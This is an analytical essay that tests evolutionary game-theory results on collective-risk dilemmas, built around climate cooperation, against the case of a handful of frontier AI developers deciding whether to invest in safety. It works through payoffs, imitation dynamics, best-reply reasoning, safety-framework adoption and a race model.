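# Whether evolutionary results on collective risk apply to governing a few AI developers

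## The collective-risk dilemma and the advice drawn from it

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which every member of a group may lose what it has unless enough members give something up to prevent the loss. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, it is a type of public goods game, in which a group shares a benefit and each member would rather let the others provide it. Here the shared benefit is avoiding a disaster, which may not happen even if the group does too little.

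Researchers built the game with climate change in mind. A country that cuts its emissions bears the expense alone, all countries gain from a stable climate, and nobody knows exactly how bad things will get if the cuts fall short. From 2011, a group based mostly in Portugal studied the game with evolutionary game theory, which follows populations of players who keep copying the behaviour of those who do better. Their papers end with advice on institutions, recommending small groups, local sanctions, rewards first and punishment later, and making people feel the risk. The game is still widely used, and *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) calls it "the leading metaphor" for studying how cooperation evolves among selfish individuals.

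Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, seem to face the same dilemma. Only a handful exist, safety work takes each of them time and money, and a disaster caused by one could ruin the rest. Whether the climate advice suits them depends on assumptions that the modellers make early and rarely mention again. Those assumptions are easiest to see in the game itself.

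### Six players with €40 each

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, had people play the game for real money in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group's target was €120, an average of €2 per player per round, or half the group's starting money. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the money in the account bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability the experimenters had announced in advance, which was 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the version of the game.

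Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that reran the 90% version as its baseline, likewise reports that most of the original groups missed the target and that only about half avoided the simulated catastrophe even at the highest risk.

A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20 for certain. If nobody in the group pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So players do better on average by ignoring the target when the risk is 10%, and do equally well either way when it is 50%. The ten failures at 10% are therefore no evidence of selfishness or short-sightedness. The result at 90% is troubling, because half of the groups fell short even though a group that cooperated earned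 five times what a group that did nothing could expect.

The later theory rests on the finding that groups responded to risk. That finding may not hold in every setting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other and the risk was private. The data did not support the predicted difference between conditions with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

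### The payoffs, with five developers

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, cut the ten rounds down to a single yes-or-no choice. Each member of a group of N players starts with an endowment b. A contributor pays a fraction c of it, and a free-rider pays nothing (the papers say cooperator and defector). The group needs at least M contributors, the threshold. If it has fewer, everyone in it loses the endowment with probability r, the risk. The payoffs are:

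- A free-rider gets b if the group reaches the threshold, and (1 − r)b in expectation if it does not.
- A contributor gets the same as a free-rider in that group, minus cb.

These formulas subtract the cost of contributing even when a disaster has wiped out everything the contributor had, whereas players who lost in the 2008 experiment left with nothing whether or not they had contributed. The simplification makes contributing look slightly worse than it was, but it keeps the algebra short.

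Now take five developers. Each has an endowment of 1, which stands for all it would lose in a disaster. Contributing means safety work that costs 0.1. Three contributors are enough to avert the danger, and if fewer contribute, the disaster comes with probability 0.9. One developer looks at the other four and works out what it would get:

| Contributors among the other four | If it contributes | If it free-rides | Better choice |
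|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | free-ride |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | free-ride |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | contribute |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | free-ride |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | free-ride |

The last column lists the best reply, which is the choice that gives a developer the highest payoff given what the others do. Contributing is the best reply only in the row where exactly two others contribute. A developer in that position is pivotal, meaning that its own contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. It gains 0.8 by contributing (the 0.9 of expected loss that it averts, minus the cost of 0.1). In every other row, contributing changes nothing for the group and costs the developer 0.1.

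Santos and Pacheco write that rational players who play this game once will defect, because free-riders always earn more than contributors in a mixed group. The comparison is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose three of the five developers contribute, so that a free-rider has 1 and a contributor has 0.9. A contributor that switches to free-riding leaves the group with only two contributors, so its payoff falls to 0.1 rather than rising to 1.

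Imitation goes wrong here because a player tends to copy another who earns more, without considering how the switch would affect the group. In Santos and Pacheco's version, a player compares itself with one other player picked at random and copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's lead in earnings and β sets how strongly the lead counts. With their value of β = 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a probability of about 62%. Players also sometimes copy someone who earns less. A contributor that looked only at its own group of five would, more often than not, copy the free-rider in it and bring the danger back.

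Contributors do better in the model than this single group suggests, because the model compares average earnings over all the groups a player might be in. Some of those groups fail because they are one contributor short, and there another player who contributed would have gained many times what it put in. Contributing earns more on average when the gains in those groups outweigh the losses in the rest.

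### Where copying leads a large population

Suppose there are a great many players, that a share x of them contribute, and that groups form at random, so that anyone may meet anyone. Theorists call this a well-mixed population. The replicator equation describes how x changes when players copy success:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Here f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and free-riders. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone behaves alike, because then nobody has anyone different to copy. The bracketed term makes contributors spread when they earn more on average than free-riders and dwindle when they earn less.

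To find the bracket, put a contributor and a free-rider in the same company, with the same N − 1 companions. The contributor is out of pocket by c (taking b as 1). In return, if exactly M − 1 of the companions contribute, the contributor completes the threshold and spares itself an expected loss of r. With random groups, the chance of meeting exactly M − 1 contributors among N − 1 companions is the ordinary binomial probability, C(N−1, M−1) x^(M−1) (1−x)^(N−M), where C(N−1, M−1) counts the ways of picking M − 1 companions out of N − 1. So

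f_C − f_D = r · C(N−1, M−1) x^(M−1) (1−x)^(N−M) − c

In words, the advantage of contributing is the risk, times the chance of being pivotal, minus the cost. The population stops changing where that difference is zero:

r · C(N−1, M−1) x^(M−1) (1−x)^(N−M) = c

In the example, C(4, 2) is 6, so the condition becomes 0.9 × 6 × x²(1−x)² = 0.1. This gives x(1−x) of about 0.136, so x is about 0.16 or 0.84.

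The lower of the two rest points is unstable and works as a tipping point. When only 10% of the population contributes, a player is pivotal, meaning that exactly two of its four companions contribute, less than 5% of the time. The expected benefit of contributing is then about 0.04, which is less than the cost of 0.1, so contributors do worse, others stop copying them, and the share of contributors falls to zero. Above 16%, players are pivotal often enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the share rises. At one half, a contributor is pivotal in 37.5% of its groups, and the expected benefit is well above the cost.

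The share of contributors stops rising at 0.84, the stable rest point. Above it, most groups have more contributors than they need, so one more rarely changes the outcome and free-riders again earn more than contributors. The share then falls back. It recovers if it drops below 0.84, because each contribution is then more likely to be decisive. About one player in six continues to free-ride at the rest point, but about 97% of randomly formed groups of five have the three contributors they need, compared with about 3% at the tipping point.

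Both rest points disappear if the cost of contributing is too high relative to the risk it averts. In groups of five with a threshold of three, the chance that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is at most 37.5%, so the cost must be less than 37.5% of the risk. At a cost of 0.1, the risk must be above roughly 0.27. Below that, contributions die out even if nearly everyone contributes at first.

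### What Santos and Pacheco found

The main case has groups of six, a threshold of three and a cost of 0.1. As in the example, cost and risk affect the outcome through their ratio, c/r. With no risk, contributors always do worse than non-contributors. Once the ratio falls below a critical value, two inner rest points appear, a tipping point and a stable share of contributors, and raising the risk moves them further apart. From the formula, the tipping point is near 20% and the stable share near 63% at a risk of 0.5, compared with 12% and 74% at a risk of 1. With a higher risk, therefore, fewer contributors are needed at the start and more remain in the end. At a fixed, low c/r, raising the threshold M makes cooperation harder to start, but more players contribute once it is established.

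These results assume an infinite population. Santos and Pacheco then modelled a population of 50 players (Z = 50) in which chance plays a part. Players copy imperfectly, and in about one revision in a hundred a player changes its behaviour at random. Such a population never settles, so they computed its stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each mix of strategies over a very long run. When the risk is high, the population spends most of its time in states where contributors prevail, regardless of its starting state.

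The small population still has a tipping point, but chance switches in strategy carry it across. At a risk of 1, the tipping point is about 12%, or six contributors in a population of fifty, and chance switches will eventually produce six. Returning to free-riding requires a much larger change, from around 37 contributors down to six. This is why the distribution is lopsided and why the paper's title refers to an "escape". The result applies to the very long run and doesn't establish how long a population of free-riders has to wait for the first escape.

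In *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) used the stationary distribution to calculate group achievement, the long-run average share of groups that meet the threshold. They weighted the share of successful groups in each mix of strategies by the time the population spends in that mix. Group achievement rises with risk in the model, and the researchers point out that success also rose with risk in the 2008 experiment. The two results are only loosely comparable, because people in the experiment stayed in one group for ten rounds and a fair share was half of what they had, while players in the model form new groups at random, choose once and contribute a tenth of what they have. The experiment supports the model's finding that success rises with risk, but it does not directly support the copying rule that drives the model.

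The finding that matters most for policy is that contributors did best in the smallest groups. Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in their population of fifty, with c/r at 0.1, first using a fixed threshold of two contributors. With that threshold, the large-population formula gives a stable share of contributors of about 80% in groups of four and about 7% in groups of 48. The share of groups that succeed falls much less, because two contributors among 48 is an easy target, and at a share of 7% nearly nine groups in ten would still reach it.

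The comparison is more informative when the threshold grows with the group, so that half the members must always contribute. Cooperation can then persist in groups of four if the cost is below about 44% of the risk, but in groups of 48 the limit is about 12%. When the cost is 10% of the risk, moving from the smaller groups to the larger ones raises the tipping point from roughly 4% of the population to roughly 45%, and lowers the stable share of contributors from 80% to a little over half. The reason is again that a contribution is less likely to be pivotal in a larger group. In a group of 48, it decides the outcome only if exactly 23 of the other 47 members contribute. That is unlikely whatever share of the population contributes, so contributing is seldom worth the cost.

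Santos and Pacheco conclude from this that many local agreements may do more for the climate than world summits. A later experiment, reported in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the idea on people. Nine players faced a target of €180 and a 90% risk, either as one group or as three subgroups of three. The experimenters read the outcome as support for Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who argued for many overlapping centres of decision-making rather than one.

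In another variant, some players belong to many groups and others to few, as some countries sit in more alliances than others. Santos and Pacheco used a network of 500 players with an average group size of seven. At high risk, the stable share of contributors was higher than in the well-mixed population. Players at the centre of large groups reach a fixed threshold easily and earn more. When they happen to contribute, their neighbours in small groups copy them. According to Pacheco and colleagues, this benefit disappears at lower risk.

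The modellers acknowledge what they leave out. Santos and Pacheco call the model a "bare metaphor" for a wide class of dilemmas. They note that real countries are better informed than the model's players and will adapt their decisions to what they know. Players either contribute a fixed amount or nothing, though real parties can contribute a little or a lot. The basic game also omits reciprocity and punishment, which might allow more cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues add wealth inequality and conditional strategies, such as "I contribute if the others do", to the list of omissions. Leaving out conditional strategies matters a great deal for any question about treaties, because treaties are largely a way to make such promises.

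### The advice

Four recommendations come out of this work, two of them from the basic game and two from extensions of it:

- Seek agreements within many small groups rather than one agreement that covers everybody, as Santos and Pacheco argue from the effect of group size.
- Let each group set up its own institution to fine free-riders, which Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, found more effective than one global institution, above all when perceived risk is low.
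- Begin with rewards for contributors and change to penalties for free-riders once cooperation is established, the order that Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, found to work best.
- Make the parties more aware of the risk, because Pacheco and colleagues find perceived risk to be the most important single influence on whether groups cooperate.

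The last recommendation, to raise awareness, is complicated by an ambiguity in r, which can mean either the probability of disaster or people's perception of it. In the 2008 experiment these were the same, because players were told the true probability of losing their money. Santos and Pacheco move between "risk" and "perception of risk", and Vasconcelos and colleagues explicitly define r as the perception. A campaign can change what people believe about a disaster without changing its probability. If players copy those who have actually ended up with more, the campaign has no effect, because nobody's earnings have changed. It works only if players judge each other's success by the losses they expect. The advice therefore assumes that players anticipate a danger they have not yet suffered, an assumption that is not part of the copying rule.

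### From countries to AI developers

The argument for applying this advice to AI is that frontier developers face a collective-risk dilemma, so the institutions that help in evolutionary models of such dilemmas should help with them too. But the models show this benefit only for games of a certain kind. The argument works only if AI development is also of that kind, which requires six premises to hold.

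1. There are many players, and they meet in random groups. Pacheco and colleagues assemble groups of N at random from a population of Z players, with Z much larger than N. The binomial probability in the rest-point formula comes from this premise and from nothing else. So does the idea of a "share of groups" that succeed, which makes sense only where there are many groups.

2. Players revise their behaviour by imitation. Pacheco and colleagues say plainly that they do not rely on individual or collective rationality. Their players copy whoever appears to be more successful, and now and then try something at random. They neither work out whether they are pivotal nor negotiate.

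3. A free-rider gains nothing beyond the saved cost. In the payoffs a free-rider is ahead of a contributor in the same group by exactly cb, which is 0.1 in the example. There is no separate reward for being ahead of the others. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) draws the contrast directly: climate models turn on the reluctance to bear a personal cost for a shared target, whereas the winner of an AI race gains a significant advantage over the rest. The same paper holds that the risks of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone together, and if that is right, even the word "collective" needs defending.

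4. The players are equal. They have the same endowment, pay the same cost and lose the same amount when disaster strikes, and any three of the five developers are as good as any other three. Even in the network variant, where some players belong to more groups than others, nobody starts out richer. The game also has no bystanders, so everyone who stands to lose has a choice to make.

5. The threshold is sharp. In the example two contributors achieve no more than none, three achieve complete safety, and a fourth adds nothing. The jump is what makes a player pivotal, and with it what makes contributing worthwhile at all. Pacheco and colleagues also tried a version in which nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, and found that enough uncertainty can destroy coordination.

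6. The risk is fixed from outside. The modeller picks r, and it stays the same however the players behave. As late as December 2024, *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* described this as the practice in the field, with a single exception. Models in which behaviour feeds back on the danger have followed, among them the one by Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, where the level of cooperation, its cost and the collective risk all change one another.

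## Few players who deliberate instead of many who imitate

In the climate models, a large population splits into random groups, and players copy whoever earns more. There are only a few frontier developers, and they don't meet at random. If one of them could build a system that ruins all the others, the group that shares the danger includes every developer, so the models' population size Z equals the group size N. If that is the only change and players still copy whoever earns more, free-riders always do better than contributors, however high the risk.

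### When everyone is in the same group

Contributors can get ahead in a large population only because most free-riders are in other groups, some of which fail. Free-riders in a contributor's own group share the group's success and finish ahead of the contributor by the cost c.

To see how this depends on the size of the population, pick one contributor and one free-rider out of Z players. If they land in the same group, they share its fate and the free-rider is ahead by c. If they land in different groups, the contributor has an advantage of r whenever its companions include exactly M − 1 contributors, because a free-rider with the same companions would have seen its group fall short. The chance that two given players land in different groups is (Z − N)/(Z − 1). On average, then, contributors lead free-riders by

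f_C − f_D = r · (Z − N)/(Z − 1) · h − c

where h is the chance that N − 1 companions, drawn at random from the remaining Z − 2 players, include exactly M − 1 contributors. The formula is a rearrangement of the payoffs that Santos and Pacheco use for finite populations. In an infinite population the fraction equals 1 and h is the ordinary chance of being pivotal, which gives back the equation for the rest points. When Z equals N the fraction is zero, so the benefit drops out and only the cost remains.

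For groups of five with a threshold of three, a cost of 0.1 and a risk of 0.9, the formula gives these values when half the population contributes:

| Population (Z) | Chance that the two are in different groups | Chance of exactly two contributors among the companions (h) | Contributor's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0.375 | +0.24 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.39 | +0.22 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.51 | +0.16 |
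| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | – | −0.10 |

Five players cannot divide into equal halves, but the last row is the same at every mix because a contributor always gets 0.1 less than a free-rider. A contributor gets 0.9 rather than 1 if the group succeeds, and 0 rather than 0.1 if it fails. The row for six players is less encouraging than it looks, because contributors' lead is positive only when exactly three of the six contribute. At every other mix it is −0.10.

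With five imitators, the share of contributors therefore tends towards zero, though random switches keep it from staying there. Under Santos and Pacheco's copying rule, with their selection strength and rate of random switching, five developers would spend about 74% of the time with no contributors and about 15% with three or more, whether the risk is 0 or 1. Publicizing the danger would not change how often such a group contributes, because risk no longer enters the comparison of payoffs.

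The modellers knew about this effect before they built the collective-risk model. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008) studied a game in which a joint effort yields nothing below a minimum number of participants and more with each participant above it. They report that when the group is the whole population, everyone ends up withholding effort, with or without a threshold. In one case without a threshold, players in groups of ten pay into a pot, which is multiplied by 12 and shared equally. Each euro returns €1.20 to the player who paid it, whatever the others do, so a purely self-interested player would always pay. Yet imitators stop paying in any population smaller than 55, because each euro also returns €1.20 to each of the other nine players, and those who paid nothing come out further ahead.

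Biologists, following work by W. D. Hamilton, use the term spite for this kind of behaviour, in which an individual accepts a loss that harms its competitors more. A developer that walks out of a successful group of three contributors loses 0.8, while each of the other four loses 0.9, so its payoff falls but its position relative to them improves. Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, describe the reverse case, a game where a single volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. A volunteer whose action is decisive gains from it, but all the others gain more, so volunteering never improves a player's position relative to the rest. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* applies the idea to companies and shows that firms with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit to hurt them more.

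How badly contributors fare depends on the copying rule. In Konrad and Morath's model, the chance of being copied depends on the ratio of payoffs rather than the gap between them, and groups of willing volunteers persist for part of the time in the long run. In their smallest case, with two players and a benefit worth twice the cost, a population limited to players who always volunteer and players who never do spends a third of its time with volunteers. That share rises towards a half as the benefit grows relative to the cost. So risk can matter a little even to imitators in a single group, though it never gives contributors an advantage.

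The effect also bears on this literature's best-known advice, to prefer small groups. Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4 to 48 players in a population of fifty. A group of 48 leaves out two players, so the chance that two given players are in different groups is only 2/49, or about 4%. Even a contribution that was certain to be decisive would give the contributor an average lead of just 4% of the risk, before costs. If contributing costs 10% of the risk, contributors do worse than non-contributors whatever the mix of the two in the population. If half the group's members must contribute, the cost has to be below about 2% of the risk for contributors to do better at any mix, whereas the limit for groups of the same size in an infinite population is about 12%. Some of the disadvantage of large groups in that comparison therefore comes from players comparing themselves with others in the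 same group, not from contributions being less decisive. Vasconcelos and colleagues rely on this model when they call a single summit of all countries "detrimental to cooperation".

The five frontier developers also do not already make up the small group that the theory favours. Santos and Pacheco recommend groups that are "small compared with the population at risk", and a group of all five developers would include the whole population.

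### When developers work out their best reply

Suppose each developer ignores what the others earn and considers how its choice would affect its own payoff. A pivotal developer then compares 0.9 with 0.1, or in general 1 − c with 1 − r, and contributes whenever r is greater than c. A risk of just over 10% is enough for it to contribute, compared with about 27% for imitators in an infinite population.

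The best replies lead to two kinds of stable outcome, called pure Nash equilibria, in which every player makes a definite choice and none can gain by changing it alone. In one kind, exactly three of the five developers contribute. There are ten such outcomes, one for each way of choosing the three. In the other, nobody contributes. Palfrey and Rosenthal introduced the general form of this game in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* and found that having the efficient number of players contribute is always an equilibrium.

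If all five developers start out contributing, those that follow their best reply drop out one at a time until three are left, and then stop, because the next to leave would bring the danger on itself. Imitators have no reason to stop at three. If only two contribute, the outcome for developers that follow their best reply depends on who reconsiders first. A free-rider would join and bring the number to three, but a contributor would give up and the effort would collapse. If each of these developers first tossed a coin to decide whether to contribute, and they then reconsidered one at a time in random order, they would end up with three contributors about 69% of the time.

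Santos and Pacheco's remark that rational players will defect rests on comparing one player with another, as an imitator does. The remark holds for five imitators, but it is wrong about five rational developers, because each of them compares their own two options. Santos and Pacheco introduce evolution as a way to avoid the failure they expect from rational players, but in a single group imitation produces that failure, and players who calculate can avoid it.

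Deliberation is only a possible way out, because rational developers can also get stuck with none of them contributing. Each would free-ride because it expected too few of the others to contribute, and given that expectation, free-riding would be its best choice. Every developer would prefer any of the ten successful outcomes, but reaching one would require three of them to start contributing at once.

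Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse AI companies as players of this deliberating kind. They list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and most of them have a counterpart in the game:

- High trust corresponds to the belief that enough others will contribute, which decides between zero and three.
- Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, as with the 0.1 that a contributor wastes in a group that fails.
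- Low advantage means that a company gains little by letting the others down, which here is the 0.1 that a free-rider saves.
- A large shared upside and a large shared downside together make up the gap between a payoff of 0.9 or more and a payoff of 0.1 or less.

All five are about what a company expects to happen. None depends on how much a rival has earned.

### Who contributes?

When developers choose best replies, the difficulty shifts from whether to contribute to who should contribute. Each developer belongs to six of the ten possible trios of contributors but would prefer one of the other four, because the three that contribute get 0.9 and the two that stay out get 1. Pacheco and colleagues mention a related three-player game, known as "three in a boat, two must row", in which each player wants to row if one other is rowing and to rest if two others are.

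A developer can try to become one of the two that refuse by refusing early and convincingly. The first two to do so save 0.1 each and leave the other three pivotal, since a third refusal would expose all five to a 90% chance of ruin. The saving is small compared with that risk, but each developer may still hope that someone else will back down. Over repeated rounds, they could also take turns refusing.

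If the developers have no way to agree on which of them will contribute, each might instead contribute with the same probability p. For that to be an equilibrium, a developer must be indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so the risk times the chance of being pivotal must equal the cost. This is the same equation that gives the rest points of the replicator equation, so the solutions are again 0.16 and 0.84. These are now one developer's probability of contributing instead of the share of contributors in a large population.

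At p = 0.84 the group succeeds about 97% of the time, but an average of 4.2 developers contribute when three would be enough. Each developer's expected payoff is about 0.886. If the developers instead agree on which three will contribute, those three each get 0.9 and the other two each get 1, so all five do better.

People seem to be good at agreeing on who will contribute when they are allowed to talk. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports an experiment in which small groups faced a choice much like the one in the example. Each member could contribute a fixed sum, and everyone received a benefit if enough members did. Groups that could communicate specified exactly how many contributors they needed and who they would be. They obtained the benefit every time, with almost no waste. Groups that could not communicate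 fell short 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had paid in more than they needed to. The paper's explanation is that each named contributor knew the result depended on them and that the others named were in the same position.

That result shows the pivotal condition holding among real people, and it is better evidence about a handful of companies than anything in the imitation models. But the experimenters told every participant the threshold. No one can tell AI developers how many careful companies it takes to avert a disaster, and a developer that thinks three others are already doing enough will not consider itself pivotal.

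An agreement on exactly three contributors also fails if any one contributor's safety work fails. Suppose that each contributor's work succeeds 95% of the time, independently. All three then succeed only about 86% of the time. A fourth contributor would raise the chance of at least three successes to nearly 99%. That developer would gain about 0.116 from the improvement, slightly more than the 0.1 it would contribute. A fifth would gain only about 0.01. Some doubt about whether safety work will succeed can thus lead an extra developer to contribute out of self-interest alone.

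The ability to name contributors also changes the effect of group size. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied players who calculate rather than copy, and who all contribute with the same probability. They proved that when the benefit requires a fixed number of contributors greater than one, the chance of success and each player's expected payoff in the best such equilibrium both fall as the group grows. If six contributors are needed and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit, groups of more than 22 cannot provide the benefit in any such equilibrium. The case for small groups therefore also holds when players choose best replies instead of imitating.

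The effect of group size is less likely to hold when players can agree on who will contribute. Nöldeke and Peña assume that players cannot assign one another roles, but they note that this assumption fails when the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's past actions. Frontier developers know who the others are. If three of them have agreed to do the safety work, the arrival of five more does not make those three any less pivotal. Having more developers does give them more to disagree about when choosing the three, since ten developers can form 120 different trios.

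### Learning from disasters

Imitation also requires outcomes to learn from. In the climate models, players who lose their endowment get a new one and continue playing, and others can compare how everyone did. Contributing spreads because repeated failures, which the population as a whole survives, keep free-riders' average earnings low.

Five developers in one group have no other groups to learn from. Until a disaster happens, the only visible difference between contributors and free-riders is that free-riders have saved 0.1. A disaster would strike both alike, so nobody would see a contributor come out ahead, and if the loss were permanent, nobody would be left to change course. Even with no safety effort and a 10% chance of disaster each year, the developers would have a 35% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and an imitator would take those years as evidence that free-riding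 works.

Developers can learn something about the larger danger from smaller accidents, and a company that survives one may well become more careful. But this takes deliberation, because the company has to reason from an accident that happened to one that has not. The information may also be poor. Askell and colleagues expect customers to know little about how much harm an AI system might do, and they allow that companies may have inaccurate information about the safety of their own products. A rival can hardly tell whether a company's safety work prevented anything.

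The hopeful results for finite populations also depend on the process running for a very long time. Santos and Pacheco's "escape" happens because chance switches eventually carry the population past the tipping point. Under the same rule and settings, five developers that all start as free-riders would go through an average of about 530 revisions before three of them contributed at the same time. If each reconsidered its policy once a month, that would take almost nine years. They would then tend to return to free-riding, because free-riders in a single group always earn more than contributors, and players tend to copy those who earn more.

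Konrad and Morath explain their stationary distribution as an average over many separate populations that all run for a very long time. The probability of a state is the share of those populations in that state at a given moment. A planner responsible for thousands of fishing villages could use this figure. For one group of AI developers, the probability has to refer to the share of time it spends in each state, which changes its meaning if a disaster is final. At the stable rest point of the example, 97% of groups succeed. A single group that succeeded with that probability in each round, and faced a risk of 0.9 whenever it failed, would have a 3% chance of disaster per round. After about 23 rounds, disaster would be more likely than not to have happened. In the models, the population recovers and continues to count towards the average. If recovery is impossible, every run eventually ends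 in disaster unless the chance of failure falls towards zero.

A developer must estimate the risk, the cost, the threshold and what the others will do to choose a best reply, and it can be wrong about all of them. It doesn't need past failures to learn from or a long run of play. A developer that puts the risk at 5% will free-ride even when it is pivotal, and nothing in the game corrects its estimate before the loss occurs.

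### Do AI companies copy one another?

Because deliberation is difficult, imitation is a reasonable habit for a company. Managers often cannot predict how a policy will affect their own results, but they can see how their rivals are doing. Companies copy products, pay structures and organisation charts, and there is no obvious reason they would not copy safety practices too.

The best test case is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in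 Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that published theirs around that date. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

The early part of this sequence looks like copying, since three companies published in eight months and their documents have a similar structure, with levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards. In the models, however, players copy those who earn more. When OpenAI published, Anthropic was a much smaller business, and its policy was three months old and had not averted any disaster that an outsider could point to. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic's idea, it was not copying a more profitable rival, as the models assume.

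Outside pressure better explains the later policies. Companies that had been in no hurry to publish safety policies did so within weeks of a date agreed with governments, and the law has since required the largest developers it covers to publish them. Pressure may have contributed from the start, because the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

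Reasoned choice is harder to rule out for the first few companies that published frameworks. A developer that wants others to take precautions has a reason to publish early, because a public commitment may persuade them that enough companies will contribute. But if developers were choosing best replies in a threshold game, they would stop publishing once there were enough contributors, and companies went on publishing well past any small number. Either a framework places little burden on a company, or it brings a private benefit with customers, recruits or regulators, or the companies were not thinking in terms of a threshold.

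The timing is therefore mostly evidence of pressure, though the motives of the first three publishers remain unclear. It is also weak evidence of how developers behave when safety is expensive. Askell and colleagues count a willingness to delay a release and to abandon a project that is not safe enough among the marks of responsible development, but a company can publish a framework without doing either. If developers do copy success when safety is expensive, the single-group result suggests that a company that sees a less careful rival pull ahead will be tempted to drop its own precautions, and the rival's lead will look like proof that they were unnecessary.

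## A prize for being first

In the collective-risk dilemma, a free-rider gains only the 0.1 that it would have spent on prevention. An AI developer that skips safety work may gain much more, because it can release a system before its rivals, win their customers, and secure scarce chips and researchers while the others are still testing. The climate game has no such prize for being first, because a country that keeps burning coal only saves money.

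In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call AI development "fundamentally different" from climate change because it often has "winner-takes-most dynamics" and because many of its worst risks may fall first on a system's own developer and immediate users. Some of the group have worked on these models themselves. The Anh Han and Tom Lenaerts helped build the best-known evolutionary model of an AI race, and Fernando Santos co-wrote the climate paper that recommends rewards first and penalties later.

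Of the two parts of the objection, the prize for speed gives developers a reason to neglect safety, but individual risk gives them a reason to take care, since a careless developer that endangers mainly itself cannot rely on others to protect it. Which reason is stronger depends on the sizes of the prize and the risk, and the race model was an early attempt to work that out.

### A race between two developers

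*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers, who each play SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE costs 1 and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s, 1.5 in the main examples. Each round also brings a market income of 4, which the two share in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe developer is found out with some probability, and then earns nothing in that round. The first to finish wins a prize B of 10,000, or half of it in a tie. A developer that has played UNSAFE throughout then has probability p of losing everything it has earned, and one that has played it half the time has half that probability.

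The players belong to a population of 100 and copy those who earn more. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then repeat their rival's previous move.

The length of the race matters most. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so an income of 4 hardly matters. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, so nearly all of the payoff comes from income.

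For a short race, then, only the prize matters. The model scores players by their average earnings per round, so a developer that finishes sooner scores higher. If the whole prize is worth 1 per round at normal speed, the scores are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, so the disaster probability p must be above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 at a speed s of 1.5. But imitation tends to favour whichever behaviour earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a property that game theorists call risk dominance. Summing each row of the payoff table shows that safe behaviour earns more against this mix only if 1/2 is more than (1 − p) × 3s/2, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 at the same speed.

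This leaves three regions. Above 0.78, developers choose to develop safely without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off developing safely but end up developing unsafely, and Han and colleagues see a need for regulation here. Below 0.33, unsafe development gives the higher average payoff and spreads by itself, so enforcing safety would lower welfare.

That last result defines "welfare" narrowly, as the average payoff of the developers, and the model includes nobody else who could suffer from a disaster. The result also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and sometimes lose it, so their total winnings would be lower at any p above zero. They do better below 0.33 only because finishing sooner raises their payoff per round. A regulator who applied the result literally would accept nearly a one-in-three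 chance of disaster in exchange for finishing in two-thirds of the time. That might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but hardly if it is a catastrophe.

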